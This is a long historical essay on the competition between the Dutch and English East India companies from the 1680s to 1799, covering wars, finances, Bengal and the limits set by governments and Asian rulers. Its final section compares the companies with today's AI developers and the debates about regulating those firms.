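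The fourth war grew out of the trading rights in the treaty of 1674. During the American War of Independence, Dutch merchants used these rights to supply Britain's enemies, and Britain wanted to stop the trade, especially in materials for French warships. Support in Amsterdam for the Americans also angered Britain. Britain attacked on 20 December 1780. By the end of January it had captured 200 Dutch merchant ships, costing the Dutch 15 million guilders, according to a catalogue note by the International Institute of Social History in Amsterdam. These figures cover all Dutch shipping. The average was 75,000 guilders a ship (our arithmetic), so probably few of them were East India ships with full cargoes.

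In Asia the Dutch Company faced an English Company that now ruled Bengal and had its own army. British forces took Negapatnam, the main Dutch post on India's south-east coast, and Trincomalee, the great harbour of Ceylon. The Dutch Company could not defend itself at sea, but a French squadron reached the Cape before a British one and kept it under Dutch control, and in 1782 the French recaptured Trincomalee. In earlier wars the Dutch had made up for weakness in Europe with strength in Asia, but now they were weaker than the British in both.

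The Dutch negotiated badly placed, because France had settled its own preliminary terms with Britain first. A letter in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 14* reports that the Dutch would not consent to losing Negapatnam. They also refused to sign without a clause on navigation like the ones in America's treaties with France and the Republic, which protected neutral shipping. They had to give way on both. Emerson Kent's *Negapatnam, Port City in Southeastern India, Becomes Officially British* reproduces the final treaty, signed in Paris on 20 May 1784. Three of its articles dealt directly with Asia:

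- Article 4 gave Negapatnam to Britain, which promised to discuss returning it if the Dutch could offer something of equal value.
- Article 5 returned Trincomalee to the Dutch, along with every other place that the British forces or the English Company had conquered.
- In Article 6 the Dutch promised "not to obstruct the navigation of the British subjects in the Eastern seas".

Article 6 was the most damaging to the Dutch in the long run. For more than 150 years their warships had turned English vessels away from spice islands and pepper ports, and at Breda they had avoided any promise about Asia. They now promised British ships the right to sail between the islands, and the British made no matching promise. The Dutch could still refuse to let others trade in their own harbours, but their monopoly on cloves and nutmeg depended on patrolling the sea between the islands.

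### The end of the Dutch Company

The Dutch Company did not recover in peacetime. In 1788 the government of Holland gave it 21 million guilders in aid, more than three times its starting capital in 1602. By the end of the accounting year 1789–90 it still owed 91.1 million guilders in the Netherlands and had run a deficit of 11.3 million that year, according to *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh as Commissioner-General (1791–1799)* (2010). The data firm Global Financial Data estimates in *The First and the Greatest* that the Company's sales before the war were around 20 million guilders a year. By our calculation, the debt equaled about four and a half years of those sales.

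In 1795 French armies helped Dutch revolutionaries overthrow the old government. The new regime replaced the Seventeen with a committee for the East Indies trade. The Republic was again at war with Britain, now as France's ally. The committee had no money for ships of its own and hired neutral ones through a Danish firm. This gave little protection because the British navy also stopped ships under other flags, according to an account on Project Gutenberg Australia. In 1797 the committee cut most of the staff in the Netherlands. The Company's charter ended on 31 December 1799, and the state took over its property and debts.

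The Company had been in difficulty long before 1780. Its costs had risen faster than its sales since the seventeenth century. According to Global Financial Data, it also sometimes borrowed to pay dividends, which left less money to invest. But its accounts can make the decline look steadier than it was, because the Company kept separate books for the Netherlands and Asia. In the 1750s the Dutch books showed a loss of almost 900,000 guilders, while the Company's capital in Asia grew by 6.75 million, so it gained nearly 6 million overall. After 1760 the Company drew down its Asian capital, and in the 1770s this made the results at home look about 6 million better than they were.

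That hidden weakness was about 600,000 guilders a year, compared with a deficit of 11.3 million in 1789–90. The increase is too large to be a continuation of the old decline, and the war is the obvious cause.

The war's debts explain only part of the deficit. If lenders charged 4 per cent, interest on 91.1 million would have been about 3.6 million a year, so by our calculation the Company would still have fallen more than 7 million short without any debt. Some of that shortfall was also due to the war, in which the Company had lost ships, trade and its main post on the Indian coast. The rest came from spending on forts, garrisons and officials that its trade could no longer support.

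The Dutch company had survived worse danger at home in 1672, when a French army occupied much of the Republic. Its sales then still comfortably exceeded its spending, and it had recently been rich enough to lend money to the state. By 1780, when the Fourth Anglo-Dutch War began, it had no such margin and could pay for a lost fleet only by borrowing. It would probably have survived the war's losses if it had still had the profits of the 1660s. Without the war, it would probably have gone on shrinking for some decades, with occasional help from the state.

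## Imitation, arming and the English turn to India

In 1680 the English Company held a few fortified towns and little land beyond them, and by 1780 it governed Bengal. If rivalry with the Dutch helped cause this change, competition increased a company's power instead of limiting it. In support of this view, Dutch force in the spice islands pushed the English towards India, and in the 1680s the English directors took the Dutch Company as their model of how to govern. However, the armed contest that followed in the 1740s was mostly with the French.

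### From spices to cloth

The English were in India before the Dutch drove them out of the spice islands. British Online Archives' *Age of Empires* dates their post at Surat to 1612, eleven years before the executions on Amboina. They needed the post for the spice trade, because islanders wanted Indian cotton cloth in exchange for cloves and nutmeg. When the English gave up the islands, they kept the posts where they bought the cloth and began to send more of it to Europe.

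The table shows what each company brought home. The English figures are estimates by the historian Maxine Berg, reproduced in UMass Dartmouth's *English East India Company imports to England/Britain, 1693-1740* (2018). The Dutch figures come from Prakash's *The VOC and the growing competition by the English and the French* (2008).

| Years (English; Dutch) | English: pepper | English: textiles and silk | Dutch: pepper and other spices | Dutch: textiles and raw silk |
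|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1664–70; 1668–70 | 20% | 63% | 43% | 36% |
| 1696–1705; 1698–1700 | 6% | 78% | 23% | 55% |
| 1731–40; 1738–40 | 4% | 76% | 14% | 41% |

Berg's shares cover only the main imports, so the English and Dutch columns are not strictly comparable. Prakash's totals are well under half of the Dutch Company's sales in the same period, so they must record what the goods cost in Asia. Spices therefore make up a smaller share of these totals than they did of sales at the Amsterdam auctions, where the Dutch sold them at a large mark-up.

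The Dutch figures weaken the argument that exclusion from the spice islands made the English a cloth company. Between 1668–70 and 1738–40, Dutch purchases of pepper and spices fell from about 4.6 million guilders to 2.7 million, while purchases of textiles and raw silk doubled from 3.9 million to 7.9 million (calculated from Prakash's shares). Nobody had shut the Dutch out of the spice islands, yet they bought more cloth because European fashions had changed. They bought it mainly in India, which supplied 88 per cent of the Asian textiles that reached Holland in 1697. The English Company would have had the same reason to buy Indian cloth even with free access to cloves.

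Exclusion from the spice islands seems to have hastened the English turn to India. In the late 1660s the English already devoted 63 per cent of their spending to cloth and silk, a larger share than the Dutch did at any of the three dates. They also had no nutmeg islands to garrison, which left more money for India. Without the Dutch they would probably have traded in both spices and cloth, and might have spent some of their small capital on holding the islands.

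In the seventeenth century the English traded mainly through Surat and Banten. Researchers at the University of Warwick find that Bengal supplied 47 per cent of the English Company's Asian imports by 1700 and between 50 and 60 per cent after 1726. The Dutch and French also bought there. None of the three companies could treat Bengal's weavers as the Dutch had treated the growers on Banda, because the weavers were scattered over a large province whose governor had an army.

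European buyers benefited from this trade. Ormrod (2003), in *The Rise of Commercial Empires*, finds that prices of Asian and colonial goods stagnated or collapsed from about 1710 to 1735, so more people could afford tea, coffee and Indian textiles. Competition between the companies must have contributed to this, although Ormrod's goods also include Atlantic sugar and tobacco.

The English overtook the Dutch in trade between Asia and Europe before 1740. In 1738–40 they imported goods worth about 23 million guilders, and the Dutch about 19 million. The Dutch were still ahead if one counts their trade between Asian ports, but that trade had been shrinking for reasons unconnected with the English. In 1668 Japan stopped exporting the silver that had paid for much of it, and the Japanese also bought fewer of the Indian and Javanese goods the Dutch brought. The English lead in trade with Europe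 stayed modest for another twenty years.

### What each company copied in the 1680s

In 1659 William Mainstone, the English Company's agent at Batavia, proposed sending an armed fleet to capture the town. "When we are strongest we may doe what we please," he wrote. The directors did not send one. After the Dutch had the English expelled from Banten in 1682, Sir Josiah Child, the English Company's leading director, brought Mainstone out of retirement and proposed a fleet of twenty-three large ships to get the port back.

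When the two boards negotiated in London in 1685, Child's side dropped the argument the English had used for thirty years, that a peaceful merchant may trade anywhere. The English now claimed to have been a sovereign power at Banten because their money had built the sultan's fortress. They asked for £20,000 for the fort and factory, £50,000 for the sultan's debts and £100,000 for lost future profits, and wanted the Dutch to pay for the twenty-three ships as well. The Dutch delegates, who had spent the same thirty years defending the rights of conquerors, answered that the English had lost a house, not a city, and that the Dutch too were only merchants living under the sultan.

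The Dutch were right about the house, since the English had supplied Sultan Ageng with guns for decades but had never governed his port. The claim tells us more about what Child wanted to build than about what the English had lost.

Over the next three years the English directors' letters to Asia referred to the Dutch constantly. The directors told Madras to raise taxes and duties as the Dutch did at Batavia, because "the Dutch wisdom in that respect" had given the Dutch their dominion. They told other posts to adopt Dutch bookkeeping and to be as strict with interlopers as the Dutch were. They grouped their posts under a few regional capitals, called presidencies, modelled on Batavia and Colombo, and sent Madras a thirty-year-old book of Dutch methods. James II gave Madras a mayor, aldermen and courts in 1687. Two years later Child boasted in print of a charter "with the same Powers and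 Authorities, as the Dutch East-India Company have". The directors wanted to improve on the Dutch mainly by treating local merchants and their own employees less harshly.

In the same decade Coenraad van Beuningen, a Dutch director who had negotiated for the Republic at Breda, led a committee on his company's finances. After months studying the account books, he concluded that fortified posts in Malabar, Makassar, Ceylon and Malacca cost too much. He proposed cutting staff and wages and controlling shipping more tightly, "following the example" of the English. He argued that they had spent very little on forts and soldiers by comparison and had still built a wider trade.

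The English Company was already giving up the habits van Beuningen admired when he pressed this example on a colleague in May 1688. Its directors had complained to Madras of the "mighty charge" of becoming "a formidable martial government in India". Each board noticed what the other company did well and paid less attention to what it cost.

The Amsterdam directors rejected van Beuningen's advice, much as their predecessors had shelved Pieter van Dam's in 1663. They extended their system of tolls and shipping passes through the archipelago, and this required more people. By 1720 the Dutch Company was sending out twice as many employees a year as it had in the mid-seventeenth century. It probably had little choice if it wanted to keep its monopoly of cloves and nutmeg. It had no garrisons in Bengal and Gujarat, where the cloth came from.

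Child would have had reasons to build forts and collect taxes even without a Dutch rival. The English had held Madras since 1639, and Bombay came to them through a royal marriage. While the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb was fighting in southern India, merchants looked for safer towns to trade in, and the English Company's towns were an attractive choice. The Company's men in Bengal complained of extortion by Mughal governors. A director who wanted courts and taxing powers from the king could also use the Dutch example to persuade him, because the Dutch company already had both.

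Ruoss gives the Dutch example more weight and traces its influence to thirty years in which each board studied the other. The letters support this for methods of government, but not for Child's largest gamble, a war with the Mughal Empire that ended in a siege of Bombay and an indemnity. Dutch officials in Asia found that war incomprehensible. So the Dutch gave Child a design for a governing company, and the expulsion from Banten made him keener to build one, but he also had motives that came from India.

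### Allies after 1688

After William of Orange took the English throne, England and the Dutch Republic fought two long wars against France as allies between 1689 and 1713. London gained more from the alliance than Amsterdam did. Ormrod finds that Amsterdam's money and commercial services underpinned London's rise, especially after 1689, until London's dependence on them faded in the 1720s and 1730s. He dates the end of Dutch primacy in world trade to the same decades. He also places the main commercial contest between the two countries in the North Sea and the Baltic, so the East India companies' quarrels were a smaller part of it than their archives suggest.

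The alliance meant that the two navies no longer fought over the companies' disputes. The English could not hope for another victory at sea that would make the Dutch Company pay, as it had in 1654, and the Dutch lost the chance to use a European war to retake a place like Run. No treaty divided Asia between them, but the Dutch concentrated on Java and the islands while the English built up Bombay, Madras and, after 1690, Calcutta. Peace between the home states removed one of the few things that had ever forced either company to give anything up, and it left the English free to spend their money on a different enemy.

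### The French war in southern India

The English Company's army grew out of its contest with the French company, whose main base was Pondicherry, south of Madras. Britain and France went to war in 1744, and two years later a French force took Madras. When the nawab (the regional ruler) sent a much larger army to take the town from them, a few hundred French soldiers and French-trained Indian infantry defeated it. The victory led both companies to drill more Indian soldiers, whom they called sepoys.

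The peace of 1748 returned Madras to the English, but the English and French companies kept fighting. Rival claimants were disputing the thrones of the Carnatic, the region around Madras, and of Hyderabad, further inland. Joseph-François Dupleix, the French governor, lent troops to some of them, and the English lent troops to their opponents. For several years the two companies fought as hired armies while Britain and France were at peace.

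A company that hired out soldiers could use the income to raise more. Suppose a prince needs 1,000 trained men, who cost 200,000 rupees a year, and has no cash. He gives the company the land tax of a district that yields 300,000. The company can pay his regiment and another 500 men. It also now has a district of its own to defend. If it refuses, the other company will take the district. Even a trading company with no wish to govern might well accept, and its directors in London would not learn of it for many months.

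Troops and officers from this contest then decided events in Bengal. In 1756 its nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta after the English ignored his orders to stop strengthening their defences. The French and the Dutch in Bengal each paid him a large sum to leave them alone. Robert Clive, who had made his name fighting the French in the south, sailed from Madras with a force and retook Calcutta. In March 1757 he and Rear-Admiral Watson captured Chandernagore, the French headquarters in Bengal, after a ten-day bombardment. Art UK's *The Capture of Chandernagore, March 1757* calls this the first step in driving the French out of the province. In June Clive defeated Siraj at Plassey, having arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, to hold back his troops and take the throne.

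The Dutch had almost nothing to do with the English company's arming against the French. They stayed neutral between Britain and France, and the French would have taken Madras even if the Dutch had not been in India. The French wars are good evidence that two armed companies can enlarge each other's power, because neither could safely disarm first. The English and French companies did this for only a short time. The English took Pondicherry in 1761, and afterwards the French were no longer a serious military rival in India, but the English kept their army.

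### Chinsurah, 1759

After Plassey, Mir Jafar gave the English a monopoly on saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder. He also let them search every Dutch vessel on the Hugli, the river that led to the European posts, and allowed the Dutch to use only English pilots. Trade at Chinsurah, the Dutch post twenty miles above Calcutta, suffered badly. Mir Jafar also had complaints about the English, because he had to give them money, land or privileges each time he called on their troops.

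*Biderra*, a chapter from an old British history of Indian battles, describes a secret agreement between the Dutch and the nawab, Mir Jafar, in November 1758. The Dutch would bring enough ships and men from Batavia to expel the English, and the nawab would have his army ready to help. Much of the evidence about Mir Jafar's part comes from Clive, who had an obvious interest in the matter, and nobody else recorded what the nawab said to the Dutch in private. But a Dutch ship did arrive in August 1759 with Malay soldiers aboard, and the Dutch said bad weather had driven it off its course to Negapatnam. Seven more came in October with about 700 European and 800 Malay troops.

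Clive had about 330 Europeans and 1,200 sepoys at Calcutta. He and his council also doubted whether the directors in London would forgive them for attacking a British ally. The alliance therefore restrained the English for some weeks, until the Dutch captured seven small English vessels and burned the houses of English agents. Clive then told the nawab that he wanted to fight the Dutch alone.

With no pilots, the Dutch ships went up the river slowly. On 22 November they landed their soldiers to march to Chinsurah, and two days later three armed English merchant ships attacked the seven Dutch ones. The English captured or scattered all but one, which other English ships caught downriver. On 25 November Colonel Francis Forde met the Dutch troops between Chandernagore and Chinsurah. FIBIS's *Battle of Biddera* gives him about 1,250 men against 1,500 and puts Dutch losses at 300 killed, 300 wounded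 and 565 prisoners. A near-contemporary account, *Hostilities of the Dutch*, gives 500 men under Forde and 1,100 Dutch troops on the march. Mir Jafar's soldiers arrived after the battle and joined the winners.

The home states dealt with the affair through written complaints. The Staten Generaal's *An authentic account of the proceedings of their High Mightinesses* (1762) records that the British ambassador at The Hague complained to the government of Holland. The Dutch Company answered with *A fresh complaint lately exhibited to the states of Holland and West-Friezland*, against the English Company's men in Bengal. The English Company published a reply by the lawyer John Dunning, *A Defence of the United Company of Merchants of England*, which listed Dutch aggressions back to 1756.

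The Dutch expedition was a serious attempt to check the English Company, and it might have worked. Clive had sent many of his troops away to fight the French, and the nawab, Mir Jafar, would probably have backed the Dutch if they had won. Their defeat left him with no European power to call on against the English. Most of Forde's men were used to fighting in India from the earlier wars, which gave them an advantage over Dutch troops fresh from their ships.

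### The revenues of Bengal

In 1760 the English replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who proved less obedient. He tried to stop English merchants from trading inland without paying duty, and the quarrel became a war. In October 1764, at Buxar, the Company's army defeated Mir Qasim's allies, the nawab of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the English Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

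The weakness of the Mughal emperor explains more of the English Company's success in India than Dutch rivalry does. In the late 1680s Aurangzeb had an army larger than any in Europe, and the English Company lost its war with him. After his death in 1707 his heirs fought over the throne, a Persian army sacked Delhi in 1739, and governors in Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad came to rule almost independently. In 1757 Clive faced the governor of Bengal, whose leading general and bankers had turned against him. The English Company had a Dutch rival both times, so Dutch rivalry cannot explain the different results. The Company's army had also improved by 1757, but because of its wars with the French.

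Dutch pressure in the seventeenth century had some influence on how early and how heavily the English invested in India, but little on the conquest of Bengal. Even without the Dutch Company, Bengal's cloth would have drawn English merchants, the French would have given them a reason to arm, and the weakened Mughal Empire would have been vulnerable to either power.

Until 1765 the English Company sent silver to Asia to cover the difference between what it sold there and what it bought. After that, it could use Bengal's taxes to buy Bengal's cloth. Its imports were worth about 25 million guilders in 1758–60, slightly more than they had been twenty years earlier. In 1777–79 they were worth 69 million, over half of it from Bengal, while the Dutch Company imported 21 million in 1778–80.

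## Limits set by home governments and Asian empires

By the late 1770s the Dutch Company could do little to stop the English Company in India, but Parliament had much more power to restrain it and had begun to use that power. Each company faced other limits besides its foreign rival. Asian rulers could besiege its towns or arrest its merchants, and its own government could withhold its charter or license a competitor at home. We can judge how much the rivalry mattered only by comparing it with these other limits.

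### The English Company's war with the Mughal Empire

In 1681 the English directors still regarded war as "contrary to our constitution as well as our interest", but five years later they were fighting the Mughal Empire. History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* explains the change partly by disorder in India, where Maratha armies had raided Surat, and partly by Sir Josiah Child's friendship with the English court. From 1682 the Company gave Charles II yearly presents, starting with 10,000 guineas, and the Crown lent it commissions and warships. Child wanted fortified ports under English authority, which threatened the emperor, Aurangzeb, because they would pay him no customs.

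The directors sent ten ships and six companies of infantry to Bengal, with no officer above the rank of lieutenant. Job Charnock, the Company's chief merchant there, took the town of Hugli by surprise in October 1686. He had orders to seize the port of Chittagong but stayed at Hugli to negotiate, within easy reach of the viceroy's cavalry. His men had slow matchlock muskets, no useful bayonets and too few light guns to stop a charge. The Mughals drove them downriver to an island, where most of the survivors died of fever. Charnock's ships were still cutting off the viceroy's customs revenue, and he was close to a compromise when a Captain Heath arrived from England, bombarded another town and evacuated the English to Madras.

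On the west coast, Sir John Child, the Company's general (no relation to Sir Josiah, according to History Today), seized Mughal ships and interfered with pilgrims sailing from Surat to Mecca. The authorities at Surat imprisoned the English merchants there and took their goods. In February 1689 the Mughal admiral, Sidi Yakub Khan, landed at Bombay with 14,000 to 20,000 men, overran the island and besieged the castle for more than a year. When he left in June 1690, barely seventy men remained to guard it.

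Das (1929), in *The Mission of George Weldon and Abraham Navarro* (*Indian Antiquary Vol 58*), follows the peace talks through the Company's letters. In September 1689 Child agreed to repay the emperor's subjects for twenty-one merchant ships. Two envoys then travelled to Aurangzeb's camp. According to one account, they begged his pardon with their hands tied in front of them, but their own diary does not mention this. The Company paid a fine of 150,000 rupees, about £15,000 (Das's text of the emperor's order gives 160,000 rupees). It also had to return the goods it had seized, and one of its officers stayed at Surat as a hostage until it did. In return, the English could trade much as before.

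The fine was less than a fifth of what the Dutch Company had paid the English in 1654. The war cost far more than the fine. The Company's opponents in London put the cash cost at £400,000, nearly four years' profit at the rate of 1676–85 (our arithmetic), though they had reason to exaggerate. The directors had wanted to be independent of the emperor, but the defeat left them more obviously dependent on him. The Company did not fight a Mughal governor on that scale again until the 1750s.

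The Dutch Company tried to take advantage of the war. Its ambassador was already in the emperor's camp, with a retinue of about 300, when the English envoys arrived. He reportedly told Aurangzeb that the Dutch were the superior nation because the new king of England was a Dutchman, and the emperor replied that the English still held the balance of power. The story comes from Alexander Hamilton, a private trader who published it nearly forty years later, so the wording is doubtful. Das finds that neither Aurangzeb's ministers nor the leading merchants of Surat wanted the English ruined. They had no reason to rid the Dutch of a competitor.

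Asian states limited the Dutch Company too. From 1641 Japan's government confined the Company's merchants to Deshima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and the Company accepted this to keep trading for Japanese silver. In 1661–62 Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander at war with the new Qing dynasty, besieged the main Dutch fort on Taiwan for nine months and took the colony. The English Company took nothing comparable from the Dutch in that century.

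### The Crown, the courts and the interlopers

The English king could decide who ran the English Company. In 1676 Charles II let the shareholders know that he would take it "very ill" if they chose Josiah Child as governor, and Child had to wait until he had reconciled with the Crown.

The king could also protect the Company from interlopers. Pettigrew and Van Cleve's *Parting Companies* lists foreign trading companies and local officials among those who helped them overseas. A foreign rival could therefore hurt the Company without fighting it, since English interlopers could find protection in ports where the Dutch or a Mughal governor welcomed them.

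In 1683 the Company sued an interloper named Thomas Sandys to get a ruling on its charter. Its lawyer, John Holt, argued that non-Christians were permanent enemies of the realm, so no subject could trade with them without the king's licence. Sandys's lawyers cited a medieval statute that opened the sea to all merchants, and called the doctrine about infidels "monkish". The Company asked only for damages, because its power to seize ships was the weakest part of its case. In 1685 Chief Justice Jeffreys upheld the charter but remarked that it would be hard to defend every power in it. Forty-five traders soon asked the king to pardon them for breaking the monopoly.

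Four years later, after the Revolution had removed the Company's royal patron, Chief Justice Holt refused to accept a seizure just because one of the Company's own courts had approved it. Pettigrew and Van Cleve show that the Company still went on issuing orders to seize English ships, with William III's support, although historians have often taken such rulings as the end of monopolies created by the Crown. William's ministers told the Company's governor that the judges thought the charter valid, but that the king wished to know "What the Company had to offer". William was fighting France and needed saltpetre and money.

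### Two English companies, 1698–1709

By 1698 rival groups of merchants were competing to lend the state more money. The Company offered £700,000 at 4 per cent interest. A rival syndicate, which included many interlopers, offered £2 million at 8 per cent, and Parliament chartered it as a new East India company. The old Company bought £315,000 of the new one's stock and kept trading. For several years the two had competing ships and agents in the same Indian ports. The new company also sent its own ambassador to Aurangzeb, but he did not get the privileges he wanted.

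The two rival English East India companies agreed in 1702 to unite. The lord treasurer, Sidney Godolphin, settled the remaining terms in September 1708, and the merger was complete by 1709. Pettigrew and Van Cleve argue that most of the interlopers had wanted a share of the monopoly's profits, so they had every reason to defend it once they could buy in.

A merger benefited both shareholders and the state. In Irwin's model of the pepper trade, a single owner earns about an eighth more than two independent sellers combined. The government took its share of the gain as a loan of another £1.2 million from the merged company at no extra interest. This raised the state's debt to £3.2 million at 5 per cent, while its annual interest stayed at £160,000.

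No government could have merged the English and Dutch companies. A merger needs an authority that can cancel both charters, make the shareholders exchange their stock and punish anyone who keeps trading separately. The two states came closest with the treaty of 1619, but no court had authority over both of them to enforce it. Even William III, who led both countries, never combined the companies. Competition between the English companies had lasted about a decade, while the Dutch Company remained a separate seller for almost two centuries.

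### Parliament takes control

After the English Company took over Bengal's revenues in 1765, ministers demanded a share, and from 1767 it paid the state £400,000 a year. Shareholders pushed the dividend up to 12.5 per cent. Then famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769–70, a war with the southern kingdom of Mysore drained the treasury at Madras, and in 1772 a banking crisis in London left the Company unable to pay its bills. It also had warehouses full of unsold tea, partly because smugglers were underselling it in Britain and America with tea from the Continent, much of it Dutch. Dutch competition therefore played a small part in bringing the Company under government control.

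Lord North's government lent the English East India Company £1.4 million at its request in 1773 and limited its dividends to 6 per cent until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year made the governor of Bengal a governor-general with authority over the other presidencies in matters of war and peace, and named him and his four councillors. The act also set up a court at Calcutta with judges appointed by the Crown, banned officials from accepting presents, and required the directors to show ministers their letters about revenue, government and war.

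Ministers could read the English Company's letters but could not change them. In Bengal the governor-general, Warren Hastings, had one vote of five on his council, and three new members regularly outvoted him. By the early 1780s the Company had fought the Marathas and Mysore and was in debt again. Charles James Fox proposed in 1783 to hand it to commissioners named by Parliament, but George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill.

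William Pitt's India Act of 1784 let the directors keep control of trade and the right to appoint officials. A new Board of Control, made up of six privy councillors, could read every paper on government, war and revenue, change the directors' orders and send secret instructions of its own. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved. The act also condemned schemes of conquest in India and forbade the governor-general to start a war without authority from London, unless an enemy was attacking or preparing to attack. Governors still conquered far more territory in the next thirty years than in the previous thirty. The act gave ministers control of the Company's power but did much less to reduce that power.

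### The Dutch Company and its cities

The States General had the legal power to end the Dutch Company whenever its charter ran out, but they used it mainly to raise money. The renewal of 1647 cost the Company 1.5 million guilders, more than the arbitrators awarded the English seven years later. The money went to support the struggling Dutch West India Company.

Shareholders who hoped the government would discipline the directors got little help. The charter required a public account after ten years, but in 1612 the States General excused the directors from giving one. Before the renewal of 1622, angry investors published pamphlets accusing the directors of enriching themselves. The new charter set terms of office and gave a committee of large shareholders some access to the books. But the city governments, full of the directors' relatives, still had the main say in choosing directors, and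 in Amsterdam the burgomasters picked them.

Dutch courts could be stricter with the Dutch East India Company. Isaac Le Maire, a former director who had fallen out with the Company, backed a voyage in 1615 that reached Asia round Cape Horn, a route the charter did not mention. The Company's officers at Jakarta seized the ship anyway, but the courts later made the Company return the ship and its cargo.

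Distance also weakened the state's orders. The Republic signed a peace with Portugal in August 1661, but the Dutch Company took Cochin from the Portuguese more than a year later and kept it.

### Employees out of reach

The directors of both companies relied on employees in Asia they could not supervise. English employees at Madras accepted a local ruler's invitation to build a fort, which angered the directors in London, who had to pay for it. In 1683 Richard Keigwin, an officer at Bombay whose garrison had just taken a pay cut, arrested the Company's governor and ruled the island in the king's name for almost a year. The king's ships recovered the island, and Keigwin received a pardon.

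Private trade caused longer-lasting trouble. The Dutch Company banned it but paid low wages, so its employees smuggled. In 1684 the directors sent a commissioner, Hendrik van Rheede, to root out corruption in Ceylon and India, and he was still doing this work when he died in 1691. The English Company gave up much of the trade between Asian ports to its employees. This reduced the cost of policing them but gave them businesses of their own to protect. Das notes that Sir John Child left at least £100,000, more than six times the fine that ended his war. The sums grew much larger after 1757. A committee of the House of Commons found that Bengal's rulers had given the Company's men more than £2 million in presents by 1765.

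Disobedient employees weakened the directors' control, but often made the Company's treatment of people in Asia worse. For example, the duty-free inland trade that led to the quarrel with Mir Qasim mainly enriched the English merchants personally.

### Ranking the limits

For this reason the ranking below covers only outside limits, not employees. It orders them by how much the company's conduct would have changed without each one. "Home state" includes courts and domestic rivals.

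| Date | English Company | Dutch Company |
|---|---|---|
| About 1620 | 1. Dutch Company; 2. home state; 3. Asian rulers | 1. Asian rulers; 2. English Company; 3. home state |
| About 1680 | 1. Asian rulers; 2. home state; 3. Dutch Company | 1. Asian rulers; 2. English Company; 3. home state |
| About 1770 | 1. home state; 2. Asian rulers; 3. Dutch Company | 1. English Company; 2. Asian rulers; 3. home state |

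Around 1620 the Dutch stopped the English from buying cloves and nutmeg. Around 1680 the Dutch could still drive the English out of Banten, but the Mughal Empire could and did stop English trade across most of India. In 1769 Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, brought his cavalry to the edge of Madras and forced the English to sign a peace treaty. His victory affected only one presidency, whereas Parliament could change how the whole English Company worked. By 1769 the English controlled the river that Dutch ships used in Bengal, so the English Company had become the main outside limit on the Dutch.

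The first-place rankings in the English column are fairly firm, because each of those limits stopped the Company from doing something it was trying to do. The ranking depends on the date, however, and one for 1698 would put the home state first, since Parliament had just chartered a replacement for the Company. Shortage of capital, which the table leaves out, may also have held the English back more than the Dutch did in 1620.

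The Dutch column is less certain. In 1620 the English had recently helped to besiege the fort at Jakarta, and their government had obtained a third of the spice trade on paper, so they could be ranked first. The Portuguese, whom the table also leaves out, may have cost the Dutch Company more than the English or the Asian rulers did. For 1680 the order of the English and the Asian rulers depends on whether we give more weight to pepper and cloth, where the English competed, or to the trade with Japan, where the shogun's officials set the terms.

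## How far AI developers resemble the chartered companies

Most writers who compare AI firms with the East India companies start from the 1770s or later, when Parliament was the main limit on the English Company's power. Most of them conclude that governments or the public must control such firms.

### Who makes the comparison

The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the English Company, argued in the New York Times in August 2026 that the largest American technology firms are taking on the powers of a state and using their money to influence the legislature, as the Company did. In 1772 about 40 per cent of the members of the House of Commons held Company stock. Parliament took 85 years to bring the Company under control, and did so only after a famine, a bankruptcy and a huge uprising. Dalrymple concludes that "States can master corporations", but he doubts that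 American politicians have the nerve to do it.

His comparison works better for lobbying than for size. He compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's annual output, but market value reflects all the profits that investors expect a firm to make, while output covers a single year. Much of his evidence about war concerns SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites connected Ukraine's army after Russian strikes in 2022. He acknowledges that no technology firm has a standing army or has conquered territory.

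In *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (The Star, July 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda argues that if no AI firm won a monopoly, the firms would compete for power with one another as well as with the state, which could make the struggle "more intense, not less". His example is a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, in which AI firms and their executives backed different candidates and AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the spending worked anyway, because every politician now knows how much the industry will pay to defeat an opponent. But when firms back opposing candidates, some of their spending cancels out.

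The firms he names are all American, so the closest precedent is the rivalry between the two English companies after 1698, which ended in a merger.

Other writers worry more about dependence. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, concerns countries that use the most advanced AI but cannot "audit, replicate, or refuse it". Its abstract describes a country coming to rely on a foreign developer's systems, then accepting the developer's norms, and finally losing what the paper calls cognitive sovereignty. The paper compares this to the way the English Company moved from trade to government. It proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory disclosure of how models behave, and a guaranteed right to leave. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026) makes a similar comparison about control of data and computing power in poorer countries.

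Allison Stanger, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has twice drawn a comparison with the English East India Company. In 2025 she likened its gradual takeover of India to the rapid entry of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency into American public life, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) applies the comparison to AI developers. She points out that users cannot take the history they have built up with one firm's system to a competitor. She wants them to be able to move it as they would a phone number, and she wants libraries and other civic bodies to run their own AI systems.

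Dalrymple and Stanger disagree about what the English Company's first charter allowed. Dalrymple holds that it already let the Company wage war and found colonies. Stanger's 2025 essay, reposted by The Jackpot as *The AI Raj*, describes a grant limited to trading posts, negotiations with local rulers and the defence of the Company's trade. The charter is closer to Stanger's description, since the Company gained most of its powers of government through later grants. AI firms have no such powers now, but the English Company also lacked them in 1600.

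### Where the Dutch Company comes in

Dalrymple mentions the Dutch Company once, in reference to its share of trade. Mukunda's column and Stanger's 2026 essay don't mention it, and the abstract of *The Invisible Charter* names only the English Company. global-e's *A Tale of Two Global Corporations* criticizes the "remarkable memory lapse of Dalrymple and others" about the Dutch. It attributes the Dutch fleet's failure in Bengal in 1759 partly to the Royal Navy, which gave the English Company support at sea that the Dutch Company lacked.

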